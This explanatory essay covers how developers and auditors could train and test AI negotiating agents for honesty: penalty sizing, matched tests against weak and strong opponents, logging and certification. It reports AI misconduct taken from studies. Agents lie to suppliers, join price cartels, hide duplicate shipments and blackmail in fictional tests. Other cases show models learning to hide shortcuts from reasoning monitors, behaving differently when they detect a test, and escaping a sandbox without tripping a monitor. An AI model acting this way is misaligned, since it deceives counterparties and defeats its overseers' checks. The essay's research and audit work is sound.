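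The second part is a large set of simulated cases with known private facts. In one case, the hospital's file might list a limit of 100, a rival quote of 90, and no decision by the board. If the advocate writes, "We have a rival quote at 70," the grader checks the file and labels the sentence a lie. In other cases the rival quote should be 70, so that the same sentence is true and isn't penalized. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid mentioning quotes at all.

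The cases should also contain temptations that don't involve a false statement. In its vending machine simulations, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and that Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A grader that looked only for lies might miss both. In the cases for the hospital's advocate, some of the vendor's quotes should leave out the support fee, and the file should record what the vendor meant to charge.

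Miceli-Barone et al. and Andon Labs have used known facts to measure dishonesty, but neither used the resulting labels to train a model to be more honest, and such training is still a proposal.

The third part is a range of opponents, from AIs that forget fees and believe everything they're told to AIs that bargain better than the model in training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested its buyer against a seller the buyer hadn't trained with, a useful but much narrower check. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, in a league that included older versions of the agent and opponents built to find its weaknesses.

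The last part is the reward itself:

reward = own surplus − *A* × lies − *B* × tampering attempts − *C* × broken limits

If the advocate buys honestly at 80, its reward is the hospital's gain of 20. If it buys at 70 with one detected lie, its reward is 30 − *A*, where *A* is the penalty for that lie. A missed deal earns nothing, so the advocate still has a reason to agree. Training on the surplus alone is well tested, but adding the penalties for lies and tampering is a proposal.

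A mistake the advocate knows about needs different treatment. If the vendor meant to charge 80 but quoted 72, the developer can calculate the surplus as if the price were 80, unless the advocate pointed out the difference and the vendor confirmed the lower price. The advocate then gains nothing by staying silent, and a small penalty for silence gives it a reason to speak up.

### How large the penalty must be

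In the running example, the hospital gets a price of 90 by haggling honestly and 80 by lying successfully, so the lie is worth 10. Suppose the grader catches 30% of such lies and subtracts a penalty *P* each time, while the deal itself stands. Lying lowers the expected reward only if

10 − 0.3*P* < 0, or *P* > 33.3.

If the grader catches only 10%, the penalty must be above 100.

The catch rate is unlikely to stay at 30%, because training changes the lies the model tells. With a penalty of 40, a clumsy lie that the grader catches 30% of the time earns 10 − 12 = −2 on average. A subtler lie that it catches 10% of the time earns 10 − 4 = 6. Training therefore shifts the model from clumsy lies to subtler ones, so the developer may see fewer detected lies while the model is still lying.

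A very large penalty looks like an easy solution, but graders also flag honest statements by mistake. If they do so with probability *f* and catch lies with probability *d*, an advocate does worse by lying than by making an honest statement of no bargaining value only when

*P* > 10 ÷ (*d* − *f*).

| Lies caught | Honest statements wrongly flagged | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0% | above 33 |
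| 10% | 0% | above 100 |
| 30% | 5% | above 40 |
| 10% | 5% | above 200 |

The penalty in the last row may also discourage honest arguments. Suppose the hospital really has a quote at 70, and mentioning it would save 10. With a penalty of 200 and a 5% chance of a false accusation, the expected penalty for mentioning it is also 10. The model gains nothing on average by using its principal's best honest argument, so it may learn to leave it out.

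The developer can lower the penalty needed by giving no credit for a deal in which the grader detects a lie. A penalty of just over 13 is then enough if the grader catches 30% of lies, but it still has to exceed 80 if the grader catches 10%. Catching more lies is much more effective. If the grader catches 90%, a penalty just above 11 is enough even when the AI keeps credit for the deal. This is the main reason to train on cases with known facts.

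The high catch rate applies only in training, however, because in a real purchase nobody has a complete file of what both sides know. Some models recognise simulations, and a model that can tell them from real purchases may learn to be honest only when a grader has the file. The practice cases should therefore look as much like real purchases as possible, with ordinary emails, irrelevant attachments and incomplete records.

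### How penalties can teach concealment

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer might check that reasoning for lies. An advocate might write, "The real quote is 90, but I'll say 70." If the developer penalises the model for writing such sentences, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out and still lying about the quote.

Google described an accidental case of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for getting a good score without doing the task properly was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning.

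Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

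If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

This was one small run that wasn't part of any production model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty a likely cause. The tasks weren't negotiations, but an advocate that can get a better price with a false quote would have the same incentive.

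Removing the penalty on reasoning may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments that trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning made it look as if they were solving the task. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that rewarding clean reasoning helped under light training pressure, but models learned to hide their intentions under heavy pressure.

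A developer of AI advocates should therefore base penalties on the messages, the actions and the case file, and leave the reasoning out of the reward. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The developer can still read the reasoning to find out why a model lied, then change the training cases or the grader.

Penalties on messages can also teach another kind of concealment. A model that learns not to invent a quote at 70 might turn to half-truths, such as the one about another supplier's starting prices. A grader could look for them by asking what a reasonable vendor would believe after reading the message and checking that belief against the file. This takes more judgement than comparing two numbers, so it will produce more false accusations.

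A second grader that never affects the reward would also help. If the training grader flags fewer lies each week while the second grader flags more, the model is probably learning to fool the first. If the developer then added the second grader to the reward, it would no longer be a reliable check, because the model would start learning to fool it too.

### Training on reasons as well as rules

Labels can't cover everything that happens in a negotiation. One alternative is to teach the model why the norms exist, so it can apply them to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this on a different problem. Older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests that gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it.

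The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a third set of examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice that fitted Claude's constitution. These examples lowered the rate to about 1%, using roughly a twenty-eighth of the text that the other kind had needed to reach the same level. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since the rate was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

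In a training example about negotiation, a hospital buyer might ask whether to sign a quote that omits the support fee. A good answer would explain that the vendor never meant to offer that price and that asking about the fee takes one sentence, then suggest honest ways to get a discount. The model might apply the same reasoning when an opponent offers the same concession twice, even if no training example covered that.

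Kutasov and colleagues also put a "ruthless" instruction, to stop at nothing, in front of well-behaved answers when training the model. They report that this reduced misbehaviour further, because the model learned to behave well despite an instruction that normally makes it behave worse. An advocate could train on similar examples, in which its principal demands the lowest price by any means and the advocate bargains hard without lying.

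Kutasov and colleagues didn't test their methods on bargaining. They found that the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, and a reward for low prices would push the model in the opposite direction. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the reward encourages it, so training on reasons can't replace the penalties.

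How well such training generalises depends on the examples. Training on the advice examples also improved performance on a separate, broader assessment. But training on cases close to the test reduced misbehaviour on that test without improving performance on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

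An AI may learn to follow one bargaining norm and still break another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games Andon Labs ran with it. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to its suppliers. Andon Labs can't see what Anthropic changed in training, so the comparison doesn't show why only one habit improved. But it does show that a developer shouldn't assume an AI that refuses to collude will also be honest about quotes.

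On current evidence, the best approach is to combine reasons with penalties. The developer can use reasons to cover situations that the labels miss, and penalties to make sure that training doesn't reward violations. Even with both, the developer needs matched tests, which repeat a case and change one thing, such as the strength of the other AI.

### Training against unequal opponents

Many game-playing AIs improve through self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself. The copies have roughly the same ability, so an advocate trained this way never meets a weaker AI, which is a serious gap in its training. If its opponent never leaves out the support fee, the advocate never practises pointing out the mistake. It may also appear honest in training only because its opponent never believes a bluff, so lying gains it nothing.

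Practising only against one weak opponent creates the reverse problem. Lewis and colleagues kept the training partner fixed because the agents drifted away from human language when both learned. Their most aggressive agent, which was trained for reward and planned ahead, scored extremely well against that partner, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's score | Opponent's score | Deals agreed |
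| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for reward, with planning | The imitation model | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% |
| Trained for reward, with planning | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |
| The imitation model | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |

The agent had learned to repeat the same demand until its partner gave in, but people often preferred no deal to giving in. Against people, it scored no better than the imitation model, while the people did much worse. If a hospital trained its advocate on one weak vendor AI, the advocate could fail to reach deals with competent vendors.

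Deterring lies also takes a larger penalty when the opponent is weak. If a false quote saves 10 against an average vendor's AI but 20 against a gullible one, and 30% of lies are caught, the penalty must be above 67 instead of 33. The developer should set the penalty high enough to deter lying to the most gullible opponent, or the model may learn to lie only to AIs that believe it.

The range of opponents also complicates the reward. Suppose the advocate usually gains 35 against a weak AI, 20 against an equal and 8 against a strong one, and meets each equally often. Its overall average is 21.

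| Negotiation | Gain | Compared with the overall average | Compared with the average against that opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor result against a weak AI | 30 | +9 | −5 |
| Good result against a strong AI | 12 | −9 | +4 |

A method that compares every result with the overall average, as Lewis and colleagues did, can reward a poor result against a weak AI and count a good result against a strong one as a failure. These errors average out over enough practice, but they slow learning. Training the model to imitate only the highest-scoring negotiations would work less well, because most of those would be against weak AIs. The developer can avoid both problems by comparing results only within the same case and against the same opponent.

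An advocate that behaves well in training might still pick up bad habits from other AIs. Suppose the advocates in a purchasing group share notes, and one of them records that a false quote won a discount. The others may copy the tactic, even if none of them would have invented a quote on its own.

The training cases could include such notes and penalise an advocate that follows the example. They could also include lying opponents, so that the advocate learns to ask for proof instead of lying in return. This approach is untested in bargaining.

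The last danger is an advocate that is too kind. To stop it from exploiting weak AIs, a developer might reward it for the other side's gain as well as its own:

reward = own surplus + *w* × the other side's surplus

Even when *w* is small enough that a lower price still earns the advocate more, this changes how much risk the advocate will take for its principal. Suppose the vendor offers 90, and the hospital's advocate can either accept or insist on 80, with a chance *f* that the deal fails. If the advocate counts only the hospital's gain, accepting is worth 10 and insisting is worth 20(1 − *f*), so it insists whenever *f* is below 50%.

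With *w* = 0.5, accepting is worth 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25, and insisting is worth (20 + 0.5 × 20)(1 − *f*) = 30(1 − *f*). The advocate now insists only if *f* is below about 17%. With *w* = 1, it never insists, because the two sides' gains add up to 40 under either deal and insisting risks ending with no deal.

At a 30% risk of failure, the hospital would expect to gain 14 by insisting on a lower price, but an advocate with *w* = 0.5 would accept 90, which leaves the hospital a gain of only 10. The hospital would probably never find out, because 90 is within its limit and the advocate would have broken no rule. A developer should therefore protect the vendor by penalizing lying, tampering and exploiting known mistakes, and leave the vendor's share of the surplus out of the reward. If the hospital wants to be generous to a small supplier, it can instruct its advocate to do that.

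## Auditing an AI advocate

Training can produce an advocate that behaves well only when it is being graded, so someone has to check how it treats opponents of different strength. A matched test does this by running the same negotiation against a stronger and a weaker AI, changing nothing else.

Economists have used the same method on people. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent pairs of testers to Chicago car dealers with identical bargaining scripts. The dealers quoted white men lower prices than they quoted women or Black men. A single customer visiting one dealer could not have discovered this, and a vendor that negotiates with the hospital's advocate once cannot tell whether the advocate treats other vendors differently.

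### How the matched test works

Suppose an auditor wants to test the hospital's advocate. The test has five steps:

1. The auditor writes a file of private facts for each side, as in the training cases.
2. The advocate negotiates with a weak AI that acts for the vendor.
3. The auditor erases the advocate's memory of the talks and repeats the case with a strong AI in the vendor's role. The files, instructions, tools and number of rounds stay the same.
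4. The auditor does this for many cases.
5. A judge who doesn't know which opponent was which scores the transcripts, and the auditor compares the two sets of scores.

Keeping everything else fixed takes some care. A strong AI rarely forgets the support fee, so if the auditor waited for natural mistakes, nearly all of them would come from the weak one. A program should insert the same faulty quote in both versions instead. A strong AI may also ask more questions, and each one gives the advocate another chance to lie. The program can make both opponents ask about rival quotes at the same point, and the auditor can count lies per checkable claim as well as per negotiation.

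The advocate might also react to an opponent's writing style rather than its strength. To separate the two, the auditor can keep the same opponent and change only how it is described to the advocate, as a small free model in one run and a flagship model in the other. If the advocate lies more to the "free model", it is acting on a belief about which opponents could catch it.

### What each result would mean

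| With the weak AI | With the strong AI | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely lies, corrects the fee | Rarely lies, corrects the fee | It follows the norms in cases like these |
| Often lies | Often lies | It is dishonest with everyone |
| Often lies | Rarely lies | It is honest only with opponents able to catch it |
| Rarely lies | Often lies | It lies to make up for being outmatched |
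| Accepts the faulty quote | Corrects the fee | It exploits mistakes when it expects to get away with it |
| Breaks no norm, gets a poor price | Breaks no norm, gets a good price | It may be going easy on weak opponents at its principal's expense |

An AI advocate that is honest only with capable opponents is especially hard to catch without testing it against weaker ones. Most testers would put it up against a good AI, and it would pass. If a hospital then used it to negotiate, the advocate would lie to the hospital's smaller suppliers, who are least likely to notice.

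An advocate that gets a poor price from a weak AI may not be at fault, since some weak AIs are stubborn. The auditor can check this by having a different advocate negotiate with the same opponent. If that advocate gets a price of 70 without breaking any norm while the hospital's own advocate keeps paying 85, the opponent's stubbornness doesn't explain the higher price.

### Scoring the measures

To find false statements, the judge compares each checkable claim with the private file, as the training grader does. The judge should score half-truths separately because its verdicts on them are less reliable.

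When the auditor plants a mistake, the advocate may correct it before accepting, notice it and use it, or never notice it. To tell the last two apart, the auditor can plant some errors that help the hospital, by leaving the support fee out of a quote, and others that hurt it, by charging the fee twice. If the advocate objects to 95% of the errors that hurt the hospital and only 60% of those that help it, carelessness can't explain the difference.

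An auditor should count attempts at tampering whether or not they work. A strong opposing AI resists more planted instructions, so an auditor who counted only the successful ones could wrongly conclude that the advocate had planted few. Ordinary software can search for hidden text, and a judge can look for visible text that is worded like a command.

For disclosure, the auditor checks whether the advocate admits to being an AI and whether it ever misstates which model it is. RealityTest, a benchmark published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in June 2026, covers the first check. It is based on how real users ask whether they are talking to an AI, in five languages and in both text and speech.

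The principal's result is the share of the surplus the advocate wins, with a missed deal counting as zero. At a price of 80, the hospital scores 0.5. The auditor should also record whether the advocate broke or revealed its limit.

If the five measures are independent and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The auditor should therefore name the main comparison before starting.

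AI judges make mistakes too. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second AI judge rescore all 11,760 negotiations behind their results. The two judges ranked 16 experiments by honesty in almost the same order (correlation 0.979) but disagreed about the absolute level. Their agreement on ranking is encouraging for a matched test, which compares two rates, but an auditor shouldn't rely on one AI judge to claim that an advocate lies in exactly 4% of its negotiations.

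A human check of 20 transcripts, as in that study, is too small to measure a judge's error rate. Even if a person and the judge had agreed on all 20, they might still disagree on as many as 14% of transcripts in general. An easier way to get a large sample is to insert known lies and true statements into old transcripts and count how many the judge gets right.

### How many negotiations the test needs

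Suppose the advocate lies in 4% of its negotiations with strong AIs and 8% of those with weak ones. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two lying rates, the number of negotiations per condition is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

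= 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 550.

That makes 1,100 negotiations in total, with about 22 lies in one half and 44 in the other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 per model for each way of distributing information. This was enough to detect the large effects they reported, but a test of that size would distinguish a 4% rate of lying from an 8% rate less than one time in five.

The test needs more negotiations when the judge is imperfect. If a fraction *p* of negotiations contain a lie, and the judge catches a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the honest ones, it flags a share *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all negotiations.

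| Lies caught | Honest negotiations wrongly flagged | Flagged when 4% contain lies | Flagged when 8% contain lies | Negotiations needed per condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 550 |
| 90% | 2% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 850 |
| 90% | 5% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 1,230 |

These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, which may be wrong. A strong AI challenges doubtful claims, which helps the judge spot them. If the judge catches 90% of the lies told to strong AIs but only 45% of those told to weak ones, an advocate that lies twice as often to weak AIs looks equally honest with both, because the judge flags 3.6% in each condition. The auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each opponent.

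Using the same cases in both conditions can reduce the number needed to about 200 pairs at best, when every case that tempts the advocate to lie to a strong AI also tempts it to lie to a weak one. But the auditor shouldn't repeat ten cases 55 times each to save work, since the results would depend heavily on those ten.

Auditors need to be more cautious about rare violations, because an audit can miss them. If an auditor sees no tampering in 550 negotiations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, a vendor's AI that negotiates 10,000 contracts a year would tamper with about 50 of them.

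### Published tests that come close

Researchers have already built most of the parts needed to audit an AI advocate. Miceli-Barone and colleagues checked honesty against known private facts, but in their comparison of general models the same model played both sides, so they didn't test unequal opponents. Anthropic compared stronger and weaker models in Project Deal and Project Swap, but to study the deals, not the agents' honesty.

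Other researchers have tested honesty under pressure outside bargaining. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked a model neutrally what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else. They counted a lie only when the second answer contradicted the first, which separates lying from ignorance. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In *AI-LieDar* (2025), Su, Zhou and colleagues gave models goals that conflicted with the truth, such as selling a flawed product, and tested them in longer conversations. Every model was truthful less than half the time.

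A matched test could combine these methods with fairly little work. Miceli-Barone and colleagues released their code and 4,561 bargaining scenarios, so an auditor could put a different model on one side, plant some mistakes and rerun the cases.

The auditor should test the whole system the hospital uses, because a well-behaved model may behave differently as part of a team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes a simulated lending task in which a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents on the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Some agents with narrow duties overlooked the wider ethical goal. The gaps were smaller with the newer Opus 4.5 in consulting tasks.

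This matters for a hospital that keeps its limit in one program and lets a language model write the messages. The model might claim a quote at 70 because another agent supplied the number, with no information showing that the claim was false. The vendor would still be deceived, and a test of the model alone would miss the deception.

### When the advocate suspects a test

A laboratory result is useful only if the advocate behaves the same way with real counterparties. AISI reported in December 2026 that this is becoming harder to assume, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Models sometimes change their behaviour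 depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI says its newer models can often tell that they are in a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Suppose the advocate suspects a test in 80% of the auditor's negotiations and is always honest when it does. If it lies in 10% of the others, the auditor measures a lying rate of 2%, while the rate with real vendors is 10%.

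In a matched test, the advocate's suspicion that it is being tested can hide the difference the auditor is looking for, because a clumsy opponent that forgets its own support fee looks more like a test than a competent one does. An advocate might normally lie to weak AIs 8% of the time and to strong ones 4% of the time, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of its negotiations with weak AIs and in none with strong ones, the auditor will find that it lies to both 4% of the time.

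AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested, so the auditor should build realistic cases from old negotiations. Even then, the auditor can't be sure that the model was fooled. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and the first strong evidence came from researchers who measured the exhaust on the road. Similarly, the auditor of an AI advocate can run the same lie-checker on a sample of real negotiations. If the rate of lying is much higher there, the laboratory figure is too low.

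Reading the advocate's written reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be, even where no penalty has taught the model to conceal anything. According to 凤凰网科技's account of AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Inventing a quote takes far less thought than solving such problems. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An auditor can still treat a confession in the reasoning as good evidence of a lie, but the absence of one is poor evidence that the advocate was honest.

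### What to record in real negotiations

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, divide oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. The last two depend on good records. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as the examination of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. For the hospital's advocate, the log should contain:

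- every message and attachment in both directions, including hidden text
- the model's version, its instructions and its limits, with the time of each change
- the private facts available to the advocate when it sent each message
- its searches, the documents it opened and any written reasoning
- each request for approval, with the answer and the name of the person who gave it

The private facts are easy to forget, but they are the most useful to an auditor. Nobody can tell from the messages alone whether the rival's quote was 70 or 90 that day. The hospital should keep the log at least until the time limit for suing over the contract has passed. That limit is six years for an ordinary contract in England.

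A live monitor that reads only actions can miss a lot. In one AISI test described by 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment. Of the attempts it carried out, 45% succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused, and AISI had switched off its safeguards. The result is a good reason to review logs afterward as well, although breaking out of a computer environment is different from lying to a vendor.

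### Who may read the log

A complete log contains the hospital's price limit, its suppliers' prices and perhaps its legal strategy. American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The log of an ordinary purchase usually qualifies for neither protection. If the vendor later sues over the contract, it may be able to obtain the log and learn that the hospital would have paid 100.

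The law is less settled when the AI helps with a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The defendant had used Claude without direction from his lawyers. A hospital that wants protection should have its lawyers direct the work and ask them before giving the log to an auditor, because sharing privileged advice with an outsider can end the privilege.

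Limiting what each reader of the log sees is a better solution to these risks than keeping no log, because a hospital without a log would have no defence against a false accusation.

| Reader | Access |
| --- | --- |
| The hospital and its lawyers | The whole log |
| An outside auditor | The messages and the private facts behind each checkable claim, under a confidentiality agreement |
| The AI's developer | Counts of violations, and any transcripts the hospital agrees to share |
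| The vendor | The messages it already has, and a verdict on any claim it disputes |

The auditor rarely needs to know the hospital's limit, except to check whether a statement about it was false, and a reviewer can do that without disclosing the number. Trade secrets need similar care because a log may include a rival supplier's confidential quote, which the hospital has no right to give the vendor.

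### How a counterparty could complain

Suppose the vendor cut its price from 90 to 80 because the hospital's advocate cited a rival quote at 70, and the vendor now doubts that the quote existed. It has the advocate's message but can't see the hospital's file. Under a workable procedure, the vendor could send the disputed sentence to a neutral reviewer, who would check it against the file. The reviewer would tell the vendor only whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. If the claim was false, the hospital would owe the vendor at least the 10 it had gained.

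The hospital could forge a quote after the complaint arrives. To prevent this, its software can send a cryptographic hash of the quote with the original message. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change produces a different code. The reviewer can then confirm that the hospital had this exact document when it sent the message, though only the rival can confirm that the quote is genuine.

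Vendors could abuse the procedure to learn confidential information, so the reviewer should accept complaints only about checkable statements that the advocate made. For example, if the advocate never discussed the hospital's spending limit, the reviewer should not accept a complaint asking whether the hospital would have paid more.

Complaints will reveal only a small part of the problem, because people who get a worse deal often don't notice. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight, so people couldn't read every transcript. Random checks are more realistic. If 4% of a purchasing association's negotiations contain a lie, a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of including at least one of those negotiations. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%.

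### How a principal could learn that it was badly represented

The hospital can spot some failures in a single log. For example, the advocate may have turned down an offer of 80 in the second round and signed at 90 in the fifth, revealed the hospital's limit when the vendor asked, or never mentioned the rival product. Software can list these events in a one-page report after every deal, with the best offer the advocate refused at the top.

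A poor price is harder to judge. Suppose prices for comparable contracts vary by luck with a standard deviation of 8, and a good advocate would pay 80 on average. A single price of 90 is only slightly unusual. But the average over 20 contracts has a standard deviation of only about 1.8 (8 ÷ √20), so an average of 90 would be strong evidence that the advocate negotiated poorly. One hospital can't collect 20 comparable contracts, but a purchasing association can compare results across its members.

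Before the talks start, the hospital can also test whether the advocate understands what the hospital wants, much as Project Swap compared agents' book rankings with their principals'. The purchasing manager and the advocate could each rank the same ten possible contracts, including one at 85 with easy data export and one at 78 without it. If the two rankings are very different, the advocate needs better instructions before it negotiates.

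According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggested such a test. It covers a failure that the matched test mostly misses, in which an honest advocate negotiates the wrong contract because it has incomplete or incorrect information about what its principal wants. In the matched test, the auditor's case file already states what the principal wants, but in practice someone has to tell the advocate.

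### Certificates

The researchers compared AI agents to American stockbrokers, whose rules show what certification could and couldn't achieve. A broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a customer's order. This duty mainly covers the search, since a careful broker may still sell just before the price rises. An auditor could likewise check whether the hospital's advocate asked for enough quotes and compared them properly. But the hospital couldn't check its deal against a market price, as a broker's customer can at the moment of the trade, because no such price exists for a software contract with its own support terms.

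Licensing exams are a weaker model for these audits because they mostly test knowledge, and a current AI could pass one while still inventing quotes. A certificate for AI advocates should depend on conduct and include the results of a matched test with their margins of error. It should also list the exact version, instructions and tools that the auditor tested, because a developer can replace the model between two rounds of a negotiation.

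The certifier should publish its method but keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise developers could train their advocates on those cases, and passing would not show how an advocate behaves in other cases.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to what employees have. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

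These limits affect what outsiders learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence it couldn't discuss. Removals mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where the report noted it, no removed information had mattered to its conclusions.

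An assessor under such terms can still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have passed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor can also judge the removals. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full text and considered the scope of the removals and the company's reasons for them. An auditor of AI advocates could treat trade secrets the same way, confirming that a hidden passage concerns a supplier's price without revealing the price.

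SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority they have. These objections are serious when the public has to rely on one assessor's reading of secret evidence.

They matter less for a matched test, because anyone with access to the two AIs can repeat it. At a dollar per negotiation, the basic version costs about $1,100, which a purchasing association could easily afford. Keeping the result secret would also be hard to justify, since learning, for example, that an advocate lies to weak AIs twice as often as to strong ones doesn't help a rival company build a better model.

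Only someone inside the company can see how the developer trained the advocate, whether it removed a safeguard last week, or how the advocate behaves with other customers. The assessors' published work at Anthropic has concentrated on catastrophic risks rather than bargaining, so a developer that sells AI advocates would have to add honesty towards counterparties to the assessors' scope. The developer should also agree in advance that they may publish how often the advocate lies to weak and to strong opponents, because once those figures exist it has a reason to call them confidential.
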